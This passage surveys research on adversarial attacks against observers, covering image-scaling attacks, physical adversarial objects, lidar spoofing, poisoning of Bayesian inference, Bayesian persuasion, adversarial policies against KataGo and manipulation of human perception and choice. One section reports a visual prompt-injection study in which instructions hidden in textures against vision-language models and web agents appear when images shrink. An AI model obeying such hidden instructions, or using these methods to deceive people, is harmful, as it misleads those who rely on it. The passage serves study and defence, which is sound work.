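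An attacker can also combine the two kinds of attack. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) does this by treating the resizing step and the classifier as a single target. Sitawarin and colleagues compared the 2021 method with their own on a nearest-neighbour resize. The 2021 method needed a distortion of 3.9 to cause any error, compared with 3.7 for theirs. To make the classifier give a label the attacker had chosen, it needed 113, compared with 33 for theirs.

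A system's exposure depends on its resizing software. The widely used frameworks Caffe, PyTorch and TensorFlow all resize with a bilinear method by default, but with different code. In OpenCV, which Caffe uses, and in TensorFlow's own code, the window normally stays the same width however much the picture shrinks, so strong shrinking leaves large gaps between windows. Pillow, the library behind PyTorch, widens the window as the picture shrinks, so every pixel affects the result and the attacker has to make visible changes. Pillow's nearest-neighbour method still leaves gaps, and it was the default for anyone who used Pillow without PyTorch in the version that Quiring and colleagues examined.

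The attacker may not even need to know which resizing method the target uses. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, point out that OpenCV and TensorFlow behave like nearest-neighbour resizing whenever an image shrinks by an odd whole-number factor. When an image shrinks from 672 to 224 pixels a side, for example, the window for each new pixel is centred exactly on one original pixel and gives it all the weight. An attacker who can choose the dimensions of the image she sends can create this condition.

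The operator can prevent the attack with area scaling, which is slower but gives every pixel equal weight. Area scaling does not show whether anyone attempted the attack, so an operator who wants to find manipulated files has to look for traces. Early methods shrank a picture, enlarged it again and compared the brightness levels of the two versions. Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, evaded this check by first giving the hidden picture a similar spread of brightness levels to the visible one. The check also missed hidden changes that covered only a small part of the picture.

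Newer detectors do better, but which one is best depends on what the attacker knows. The altered pixels lie at regular intervals, which creates peaks in the picture's frequency spectrum at positions the operator can calculate. Quiring, Müller and Rieck found that checking for these peaks caught every static attack that replaced the whole picture and about 90% of those that changed a small area, but failed against attackers who adapted to it. Methods that examine the pixels directly caught only about three-quarters of the small static changes, but remained effective against adaptive attackers. The researchers recommend using both.

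### Instructions that appear at small sizes

Shrinking an image can also reveal text. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes generated scenes with busy textures, such as foliage or woven cloth, whose broad pattern of light and dark spells out an instruction. Given the full-size image, a vision-language model usually describes the leaves or cloth. When the image shrinks, the fine texture averages out and the letters become readable. This is a form of prompt injection, since the attacker hopes the model will obey the text.

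Zhao and colleagues made 300 such pictures, each 512 × 512 pixels, and asked four commercial models to describe each one and report any text. An attack counted as a success only if the model missed the instruction in the full-size picture but reported it in the shrunken one. They used a different, open model to select their training pictures and finalized the 300 test pictures before showing them to the commercial models.

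| Size after shrinking | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

At 64 × 64, the success rates for the four models were similar, from 54% for Gemini 3 Flash to 63% for Qwen3.5-Plus. They differed more at 128 × 128, with 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 7% for Gemini. Zhao and colleagues themselves shrank the pictures as a stress test, and 64 × 64 leaves one pixel in 64. The high success rate therefore applies only to systems that shrink pictures this much, for example to make thumbnails, and an attacker would need to know that the target does this.

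A model can also read a hidden instruction without obeying it. Zhao and colleagues placed the pictures on web pages and let two models browse them as agents. Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden instruction in 68% of cases and GPT-4o in 30%, but they took a relevant harmful action in only 4.0% and 3.7%. Pictures from a simpler method led to harmful actions in 2.3% and 1.7% of cases, a difference of five or six cases in 300 trials for each agent.

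The usual remedies for image-scaling attacks do not work here, because the message is in the broad structure of the picture rather than in a few selected pixels. In a separate test on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 68% of attacks succeeded without a defence. The rate was between 67% and 69% with each of five defences, including area scaling, blurring and JPEG compression.

Zhao and colleagues instead propose a consistency check called ScaleGuard, which compares the model's reading of the full-size picture with its readings of nine smaller versions, made at three sizes with three resizing methods. If text that is missing from the large version keeps appearing in the small ones, the check rejects the picture.

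| Attacker | Success without the check | Success with the check | Harmless pictures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 43 of 70 (61.4%) | 17 of 70 (24.3%) | 0 of 70 |
| Knows the check | 17 of 40 (42.5%) | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 0 of 40 |

The informed attacker had access to the finished check and retrained her picture generator on eight attacks that had evaded it. This lowered the check's rejection rate for attack pictures from 40% to 27.5%. But her pictures also worked less often without the check, so her overall success rate was lower than the static attacker's. The two groups were tested on different sets of pictures, so part of the difference may be chance.

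The attacker in the tests had only one round of retraining, and a real one could continue for longer. The tests are also small, so rejecting none of 70 harmless pictures is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 4%, which would be too high for many services. The check also has to read each picture ten times.

### Deceiving a camera

An attacker who alters a physical object knows even less about the channel. The driver in the car park does not know the exact angle or distance from which the camera will photograph her plate, or whether the sun will be shining, so a mark computed for one photograph may fail in another.

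She can deal with this by computing the attack for many conditions at once. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, call the method expectation over transformation. Instead of one channel t, the attacker considers a whole range of possible channels and chooses the x′ that maximizes

E[log P(z | t(x′))],

the average, over all these channels, of the log-probability that the classifier gives to the false label z. In practice she simulates a batch of photographs with random angles, distances and lighting, averages their gradients, takes a small step and repeats with a new batch.

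Suppose five viewing conditions are equally likely. One mark works 90% of the time in one condition and never in the others, so its overall success rate is 18%. Another works 50% of the time in all five. The first mark is better for an attacker who knows that its one condition will hold, while the second is better for an attacker who doesn't know which condition to expect. The second mark will usually have to be larger or more visible, because its effect can't depend on details that appear from only one angle.

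Athalye and colleagues tested the method on a 3D-printed turtle with a surface pattern computed to make a classifier label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times, gave another wrong label 16 times and labelled it a turtle twice. For a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, the corresponding figures were 59, 31 and 10. The attackers had full knowledge of the classifier but only a rough idea of the viewing conditions, and for the turtle this was enough. The method is not guaranteed to work in conditions outside the simulated range, such as when a plate is covered in mud.

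### False echoes in laser ranging

Many self-driving cars also carry lidar, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. Light travels about 30 centimetres per nanosecond and has to go out and back, so each nanosecond of delay adds about 15 centimetres to the measured distance. An attacker can create false reflections by shining her own pulses at the sensor, but to place one at a chosen distance, she has to know when the sensor fires.

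Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, studied the software that turns lidar points into objects in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system. They found that adding false points without regard to this software did not reliably produce a false obstacle. When they used their knowledge of the software to arrange the points, the success rate rose to about 75%. An attacker using this method needs to know both the channel and the inference rule.

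Some newer sensors vary the timing of their pulses at random. Suppose the firing time varies evenly over one microsecond and the attacker can't observe it in time to react. Her false points then scatter over a range of 150 metres. If she needs an obstacle to appear within a particular metre, each point has less than a 1% chance of landing there, so she can expect fewer than one of every 100 points to be in the right place. Learning past timings doesn't help her, because the timing changes randomly with every pulse.

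Randomizing the timing of a lidar's pulses makes it hard for an attacker to fake a reading at a specific distance, but it protects less well against an attacker who only wants to hide a real object. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2024), which tested nine lidar models, describes an attack that floods the sensor with rapid pulses. The attacker doesn't need to match the sensor's timing, because a false reflection at almost any distance can displace the true one.

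### Observers with several sensors

A car that combines a camera with lidar can check their readings against each other. Whether this helps against an attack depends on how the car combines the readings and what error the attacker wants to cause.

Suppose an attack fools the camera 80% of the time and the lidar 30% of the time, independently, whether it aims to create a false obstacle or hide a real one.

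| When the car brakes | Success in creating a false obstacle | Success in hiding a real obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| If either sensor reports an obstacle | 86% | 24% |
| Only if both report it | 24% | 86% |

Adding a sensor makes one of these attacks harder and the other easier. An attacker who knows the rule for combining sensor readings can tell which attack requires fooling only one sensor. A more cautious car could treat any disagreement between sensors as a fault and slow down, but an attacker who only wants to delay the car could then succeed by fooling either sensor.

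The 24% figures also assume that the attacker has to fool each sensor separately, but a single object can sometimes fool both. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) altered the shape of ordinary objects such as traffic cones. An object's shape affects both how it looks to a camera and how it reflects laser pulses, so they could search for a shape that both parts of the system would fail to detect. They report success rates above 90% at hiding objects from systems that combine the two sensors. They had full knowledge of the combined system, which they needed to compute how a change of shape would affect both sensors.

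## How the observer updates its beliefs

Most of the observers discussed so far judge a single picture or a single set of readings. Many others form a belief from several pieces of evidence. The effect of a false report on these observers depends on what they believed beforehand, what else they have received and whether they allow for the possibility that someone is lying.

### Planted reports

A bank's monitoring program estimates the probability that criminals have taken over an account, and freezes the account if the probability reaches 50%. A shopkeeper wants the bank to freeze a competitor's account, which criminals have not taken over, so she sends the bank two false reports of suspicious payments.

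The program starts from a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. It updates these odds by Bayes's rule:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the account is hijacked than if it is safe. According to the program's settings, a report like her first one arrives for 60% of hijacked accounts and 10% of safe ones, a ratio of 6. For the second, the figures are 40% and 20%, a ratio of 2. The first report raises the odds of a hijacking to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. The second raises them to 12 to 9, or 57%, and the program freezes the account.

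Multiplying the two ratios makes sense only if the reports are independent. If both come from the same network address, the program may treat the second as a copy of the first and give it a ratio of 1. The probability then stays at 40% and the account stays open.

The true likelihood ratio of both reports is 1, because the shopkeeper would send them whether or not the account was hijacked. But her success depends on the ratios the program uses. She could know exactly how often real hijackings lead to such reports and still fail if she didn't know how the program handles two reports from one address. She also needs a rough idea of the probability of hijacking that the program starts from. If it started from 5%, both reports would raise the probability only to 39%.

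She can partly make up for this ignorance by sending more evidence. A third independent report with a ratio of 2 would be enough even from a starting point of 5%, but each extra report gives the bank another chance to notice her.

### Altering a sequence of signals

Some observers track things that change over time. A hidden Markov model describes something that is in one of several hidden states, such as a machine that is working, worn or broken. At each step it may move to another state, and it gives off a signal whose probability depends on its current state. The observer sees only the signals and uses Bayes's rule to infer the states.

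In *Manipulating Hidden-Markov-Model Inferences by Corrupting Batch Data*, Caballero, Camacho and colleagues (2024) attacked a model with three states, six possible signals and five time steps. The attacker could try to replace any of the five signals before the observer analysed them, but each replacement could fail. She knew what kind of model the observer used but was unsure of its probabilities.

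When the attacker knew the probabilities fairly precisely and 95% of replacements worked, changing one signal raised the observer's probability for state 1 at the third step from almost zero to about 80%. In another test, one change lowered the probability for state 2 from about 95% to 10%.

A single signal can have a large effect because the model's settings make some signals far more likely in one state than in the other. The original third signal was a 6, which appears 20% of the time in state 2 but only 0.1% of the time in state 1. Signal 1 appears 69.9% of the time in state 1 and 0.1% of the time in state 2. Replacing the 6 with a 1 therefore multiplies the odds of state 1 against state 2 by about 140,000, which easily outweighs the four signals the attacker left unchanged.

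Caballero and colleagues tried every possible attack on the five signals. Most attacks that changed only a few signals did not work well, so an attacker who wants to change little has to know which signal to change. Changing many signals blindly typically worked better, but the results varied widely.

In a second set of tests, the attacker was less sure of the probabilities and only 75% of replacements worked. Her attacks tended to do worse, but this doesn't show how much her uncertainty mattered, because the extra failed replacements alone would lower the one-signal attack's average result from about 78% to 62%. Her estimates were centred on the true values in both sets of tests. In the second set, she would have estimated a true probability of 85% as somewhere between about 78% and 92%. An attacker whose estimates were consistently too high or too low could do much worse.

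### Deleting and repeating records

An attacker can also change an observer's conclusion using only genuine evidence. In *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025) studied an attacker who can delete or repeat records but not alter them. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior odds by each record's likelihood ratio, so deleting a record removes its ratio and including it twice squares the ratio.

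One of their targets was an analysis of a microcredit trial with 16,560 businesses in Mexico. The original data gave an average effect on profits of −4.71, with a 95% interval that just included zero, so there was no reliable sign that the loans helped. Twenty deletions and repetitions, affecting 0.12% of the records, raised the estimate to 6.28, with an interval from 0.02 to 12.43. A government relying on the altered data would probably have expanded the programme.

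In the second example, which used 404 records of house prices, the attacker wanted to hide the effect of the number of rooms on price. By changing about 7% of the records, she cut the estimated effect from 3.2 to 0.8 while leaving that of a house's age almost unchanged, so someone who checked only the other results would have seen little wrong. The operator could remove repeated records, but real data often contain genuine duplicates, and deletions alone are much harder to detect.

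The attacker in these tests knew the statistical model and all the data, but she may not need to know the observer's prior, the belief it held before seeing any data. When Carreau and colleagues reran the housing attack with a different prior, the attack chose similar records to delete and duplicate. The prior matters a great deal to the shopkeeper, who sends only two reports, but it has little influence on a conclusion drawn from hundreds of records. The attacker still has to know how the observer weighs each record.

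### Choosing an attack for an uncertain target

Game theorists usually assume common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's options, aims and beliefs. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, argue that this assumption is unrealistic in security, and use adversarial risk analysis instead. This method analyzes the game from one player's point of view, and she assigns probabilities to everything she doesn't know about her opponent.

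Suppose the attacker thinks there are K possible observers, and that observer k is the real one with probability pₖ. If attack x′ would succeed against observer k with probability Sₖ(x′), she chooses the x′ that maximizes

p₁S₁(x′) + p₂S₂(x′) + … + p_K S_K(x′).

The designers of the 3D-printed turtle did much the same when they averaged over viewing conditions. Here the attacker averages over possible observers.

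Suppose the shopkeeper thinks there is a 70% chance that the bank's program would count both reports if she sent them herself, and a 30% chance that it would treat the second as a copy. She could instead ask an accomplice with a separate address to send the second. The program would count his report either way, but there is a 20% chance that he will back out.

| Plan | Success if the program counts both reports | Success if it detects copies | Expected success |
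|---|---|---|---|
| Send both herself | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Use the accomplice | 80% | 80% | 80% |

She should use the accomplice. If she could find out which program the bank had, she would send both reports herself in the first case and use the accomplice in the second. Her chance of success would then be 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 80% = 94%, which is 14 percentage points higher than without that knowledge. If she were already more than 80% sure that the program counted both reports, she should send both herself.

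The attacker in the hidden Markov model solves a larger version of this problem. She averages over many possible sets of probabilities and over which replacements will fail, and subtracts a penalty for each signal she changes. When Caballero and colleagues gradually raised the value of deceiving the observer relative to this penalty, the best attack stayed the same over long stretches and then suddenly changed.

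### An observer that allows for deception

An observer can use the same reasoning about attackers. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) distinguishes an unaware classifier, which finds the most likely label for an input x′ by assuming that x′ is the original, from an aware classifier, which accounts for the possibility that someone may have changed the input before it arrived. To find the aware classifier's label, Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, simulate what various attackers might do and work backwards to the inputs they could have started from.

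Suppose the bank's program assumes a 10% chance that someone is trying to get the account frozen and would send both reports whether or not it was hijacked. If the account is hijacked, the probability of receiving both reports is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.1, or about 0.32. If it is safe, the probability is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1, or about 0.12. The combined likelihood ratio is 2.7 instead of 12, and the probability the program assigns to a hijacking is 23% instead of 57%.

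The second report even counts against the shopkeeper, because the program would have been at 27% after the first. Two such reports about a safe account are unlikely to occur by chance, so together they are evidence of a plot.

The drawback of this protection is that the program would also have stopped at 23% if criminals really had taken over the account and two honest people had reported it.

### When the observer knows the sender's policy

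The bank's program has to estimate how likely an attack is. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) consider an observer who knows exactly how the sender decides what to report. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if she believes the probability of guilt is at least 50%.

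The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for instance which witnesses to call and which tests to order. The judge knows these choices, and the prosecutor must report the result honestly. An investigation that reveals nothing leads to no convictions, because the judge still puts the probability of guilt at 30%. One that always reveals the truth leads to convictions in 30% of cases.

The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of innocent ones. The likelihood ratio of a "guilty" result is then 1 ÷ (3/7) = 7/3, which turns prior odds of guilt of 3 to 7 into even odds. The judge now believes the defendant is guilty with 50% probability, so she convicts. This happens in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases, and half of the people she convicts are innocent.

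No investigation can raise the conviction rate above 60%. If the judge uses Bayes's rule and knows the policy, her beliefs averaged over all cases must equal the prior of 0.3. If she convicts in a share c of cases, each time believing that guilt is at least 50% likely, then 0.5c can't exceed 0.3, so c is at most 0.6. In general, the limit is the prior divided by the threshold. For the bank's program, which has a prior of 10% and acts at 50%, the limit would be 20%.

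If the prosecutor always reported guilt, a judge who took every report at face value would convict everyone. If the judge knows his policy, the highest conviction rate the prosecutor can achieve falls from 100% to 60%, however much he knows about her. She still convicts many innocent people, but she isn't misled about the odds, since half of the defendants she considers 50% likely to be guilty are guilty.

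The prosecutor's ignorance can lower his conviction rate further. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who, unlike the judge, doesn't know the prior probability of guilt. If he overestimates it, he loses every conviction. For example, if he designs his investigation for a prior of 0.3 and the true figure is 0.2, a "guilty" result raises the judge's belief in guilt to only 37%, so she never convicts. A prosecutor who knew the prior could have won 40% of cases. Underestimating the prior does much less harm. If the true figure is 0.4, the same investigation wins 66% of cases out of a possible 80%.

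A similar risk applies to the judge's threshold. Robertson considers a judge who weighs the loss from a wrongful conviction more heavily than the gain from a just verdict. The prosecutor can benefit from persuasion even if the judge is extremely averse to such losses, but only if he doesn't underestimate her aversion.

### When the assumptions fail

The prosecutor has to commit to a policy before he knows the result. If he could report whatever he liked afterwards, he would always report guilt. A judge who understood this would learn nothing from his reports and acquit everyone, so the prosecutor would do worse than if he had committed.

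*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* covers the cases in between, where a report sometimes follows the official policy and sometimes contains whatever the sender prefers, and the receiver can't tell which. Suppose a known share of the prosecutor's reports is corrupt and always reads "guilty". If at least 4/7 of reports are honest, he can still win 60% of cases by making the honest investigations stricter. Below that share, a "guilty" report can't raise the judge's belief in guilt to 50%, so she never convicts.

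The judge must also start from a correct prior. If she believes that 30% of defendants are guilty when only 10% are, the prosecutor's investigation leads her to convict in 49% of cases, compared with at most 20% if her prior were correct. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* analyses senders and receivers who start from different beliefs.

Finally, the judge must apply Bayes's rule correctly. Kamenica's (2019) review restricts the subject to receivers who understand how the information arises and respond to it rationally. If the judge instead overreacts and squares every likelihood ratio, a ratio of about 1.5 is enough to persuade her, and a prosecutor who knows this can win up to 76% of cases. If she underreacts and takes the square root, he can win at most 43%. If he wrongly assumed that this underreacting judge followed Bayes's rule, he would win no cases,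 because his "guilty" results would raise her belief in the defendant's guilt to only 40%.

A feint is a deception in which the sender makes no commitment and the observer knows the sender may be bluffing. Suppose an army can land on either of two beaches, makes visible preparations at one, and lands on the other with probability f. The defenders can guard only one beach. The army lands undefended with probability f if they guard the beach with the preparations, and with probability 1 − f if they guard the other. Defenders who know f can therefore limit the army's chance of success to at most 50%. To reach 50%, the army has to feint exactly half the time, and the defenders then learn nothing from its preparations about where it will land.

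The army can succeed more than 50% of the time only if the defenders are wrong about f, the frequency of feints. If they expect feints 20% of the time, they will guard the beach where they see preparations, and an army that knows this can feint every time and always succeed. The army loses this advantage once the defenders notice the pattern.

### Weak players that beat a strong Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory, and they capture groups of stones by surrounding them completely. KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search then improves these estimates by looking at possible continuations. The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches before each move.

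KataGo learned by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it. They had grey-box access, meaning they could run KataGo's network on any position and see its output, but could not read its parameters or compute gradients. They played their attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo many times, and the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

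The first attacker tricked the Go program KataGo into ending the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. Once KataGo had a simple rule against passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against KataGo with this rule in place. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowers this estimate only one move before it loses the ring. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet both attackers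 lose to human amateurs, because they have learned little about Go except how to exploit KataGo's mistakes.

In one test, success depended heavily on how accurately the attacker predicted KataGo's moves. Against KataGo with a small search of 8 visits, the first attacker won 88% of games when it simulated this search exactly, but only 15% when it predicted KataGo's moves as if there were no search. For the ring attack, exact simulation made no difference in tests with up to 128 visits, because the attacker won nearly every game without it.

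The trained attacker transferred poorly to other programs, partly because it kept predicting their moves as if they were KataGo. Without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. The weakness itself was much more widespread than these win rates suggest. A Go expert on the team learned the ring strategy from game records and, without a computer's help, used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by other people. Unlike the trained attacker, a person who understood the strategy could adapt it to a new opponent. The expert also beat Leela Zero, and other players have used the strategy against several more programs.

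### Whether retraining repaired the fault

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions where a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version with 32 visits per move. But Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further against the retrained versions, and it began winning again.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo, which had more of this training, and two other defences. In one, they alternately trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's architecture was at fault. The table shows how attackers trained against each defence performed. The first row comes from Wang and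 colleagues.

| Target | Attack | Target's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New trick using sacrificed stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, last attacker from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
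| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Retraining made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the table won 4% of games when its target used 4,096 visits, while the original attacker had won 97.3% against the original KataGo at the same setting. But every defence that stopped an old attack failed against a new one. Most of these new attacks look to a human like slight variations on the ring strategy. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough variety of attacks might still work, but over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them.

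Because the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays against itself may rarely face an opponent that uses a ring attack, and so may never learn to judge the danger correctly. They did not test this by training a program another way. Human beginners, by contrast, can learn to defend against the ring attack from a simple explanation.

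## Human observers

The programs that beat KataGo trained against an exact copy of their target. Nobody has a copy of a person, so an attacker must work from a substitute, such as an image classifier, a model fitted to other people's choices, or a few facts about the individual. How good the substitute must be differs greatly depending on whether the attacker is trying to fool someone's vision, influence their choices or persuade them.

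### Pictures built on networks and shown to people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, used image networks as surrogates for human vision. They attacked ten networks at once to improve transfer. They gave each network a first step that blurs the picture away from its centre, as the eye does, so the attack could not rely on details a viewer would not see. They changed colour values by up to 32 steps out of 255. Viewers could notice such changes, but with enough time they generally recognized the original object.

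Each of 38 volunteers saw pictures for about 70 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". Almost any visible change makes a picture harder to recognize at this speed, so in one of their controls Elsayed and colleagues turned the computed change upside down before adding it to the picture. This preserves its strength and texture but ruins its effect on networks. The volunteers made more mistakes when the change was the right way up. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) describe what appears to be the same experiment and put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points.

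In the other control, neither answer was correct. A volunteer might see an aeroplane that the attackers had altered towards "dog", and have to call it a cat or a dog. Volunteers chose the attackers' label more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, whereas poor image quality alone would have favoured neither answer.

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used smaller changes, from 2 to 16 steps out of 255. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of a picture side by side, such as an omelette altered towards "cat" and the same omelette altered towards "truck". They had to say which looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck. Both versions carried a computed change, so people could not produce the right pattern of answers by picking the more distorted one.

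With changes of only 2 steps, people chose the predicted picture 52% of the time, while a network that the attackers had not used chose it 85.3% of the time. An observer that follows the change on a share q of trials and guesses on the rest will choose the predicted picture on q + (1 − q)/2 of all trials. By this model, the change determined about 4% of the human answers and 71% of the network's. Even 4% overstates how often people were deceived, because they could choose the predicted picture without believing that the omelette was a cat. When people classified single altered pictures, they made relatively few errors even at 16 steps.

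In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found much larger effects by changing the surrogate. They compared a network with ordinary training to adversarially trained networks of the same architecture. The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. The largest changes to the pictures in the main tests had a Euclidean length of 30, or about 20 steps out of 255 for a typical colour value.

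| Experiment | Surrogate | Size of change, out of 255 | Viewing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | Ten networks with simulated eye blur | Up to 32 | 63–71 ms | 4–9 points more errors than with the change upside down |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | Several networks | Up to 2 | Unlimited | 52% chose the predicted picture (chance: 50%) |
| Gaziv and colleagues | One adversarially trained network | About 20 on average | 200 ms | 60% chose the attacker's label (chance: 11%) |

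When Gaziv and colleagues aimed for any wrong answer, about 90% of responses no longer matched the original animal. Targeted changes of the same size made with the ordinary network had no effect. Mixing in part of a real picture of the target animal, up to the same limit, did no better than chance. These comparisons hold the task fixed, unlike those between rows of the table, so they show how much the choice of surrogate matters. Like the defended classifiers described earlier, people are easier to fool with a defended surrogate than with an ordinary one.

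The match is still imperfect. Changes typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as they disrupted a second adversarially trained network. Training against larger changes did not always help, since a network trained to resist changes of length 3 was a better guide than one trained to resist changes of length 10.

These results may not show deception. Gaziv and colleagues' altered pictures contain recognizable features of the target animal, so a viewer who sees parts of a bird and answers "bird" may be describing the picture accurately. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference to the untargeted results, so haste alone probably doesn't explain them, but the experiment did not establish what people would say after a long look. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that anyone trying to fool people who have unlimited time to look needs some way to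 decide what a picture really shows other than asking people.

Other experiments used images that look to people like patterns or static but that networks label confidently. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone found that people could often anticipate the network's label. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers attribute much of this agreement to educated guesses from features such as colour, and found that it fell almost to chance when they controlled the choice of images and answers. People who can predict a network's mistake also don't necessarily make it themselves. Because of their controls, the experiments by Elsayed and Veerabadran give better evidence that people and networks share some visual habits, though people mostly rely on them far less.

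### Steering choices with a learned model

An attacker can also build a surrogate from human behaviour itself. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, did this in three simple games. They first recorded people playing without any interference. They then trained a network to predict each player's next choice from her earlier choices and their results. This network keeps a running summary of the player, h, and updates it after every choice a and reward r:

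hₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ, aₜ, rₜ).

Next they trained a second network, the adversary, against simulated players produced by the first. The adversary took the summary h as input and chose what the player would experience next, learning by trial and error which choices served its goal. Finally, they tested it on new people. As each person played, the first network updated its summary from her real choices, so the adversary could adapt to her without earlier data on her.

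In the first game, people repeatedly chose between two options that sometimes paid a reward. The adversary tried to make them favor one option, but it had to assign the same number of rewards to each. People chose the adversary's target option about 70% of the time.

This is possible because people see only the rewards they collect. Suppose each option gets 25 rewards. The adversary places the 25 for its preferred option on rounds when the player has an 80% chance of choosing that option, so she collects about 20. It places the other 25 on rounds when she has only a 10% chance of choosing the second option, so she collects two or three. Every reward she sees is genuine, but she will conclude that the first option is rewarded far more often. The method resembles the selective deletion of records in the previous section, except that the adversary has to predict which evidence the player will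 not see.

In the second game, people had to press a button for one symbol and not press it for another, so their mistakes were lapses of control rather than false beliefs. The adversary raised the number of mistakes by almost 25% by rearranging the order of the symbols.

In the third game, which was about trust, a person decided in each of several rounds how much money to invest with a trustee. The investment grew, and the trustee chose how much to pay back. The adversary played the trustee. One version tried to maximize its own earnings and another tried to make both players' earnings equal, and each moved the outcome towards its goal. The first version had to repay enough early on to keep the person investing, so its strategy could include giving a false impression of generosity.

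In all three games, a model of people in general plus a record of one person's recent choices was enough to deceive that person. But the games had few options and quick feedback, which makes people unusually easy to model. The results also do not show how quickly success would fall with a less accurate model.

### Personalised and generic messages

Persuasion experiments can directly vary what the persuader knows about each person. How much this knowledge helps depends on how differently people respond to the same arguments, and if everyone responded alike, it would add nothing. Suppose half of an audience moves 10 points after an economic argument and 8 after a moral one, while the other half moves 8 after the economic argument and 10 after the moral one. Sending everyone the same argument moves opinion by 9 points on average. Choosing the better argument for each person every time moves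 it by 10, and choosing correctly 70% of the time moves it by 9.4.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 wrote short political messages for people who had given up to nine facts about themselves, such as age and party. Some people received a message tailored to these facts, some received one tailored to false facts, and some received the model's best generic message. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinion compared with no message.

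| Issue | Generic | Tailored to correct facts | Tailored to wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, correctly tailored messages did no better than the generic message, and the difference could be due to chance. Wrongly tailored messages did significantly worse than the generic one, so a persuader with unreliable data might do best to ignore it. Knowing more facts did not reliably help either. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have represented each group's beliefs poorly or reduced its members to a stereotype, which would mean the attacker had correct facts about the person but used them badly.

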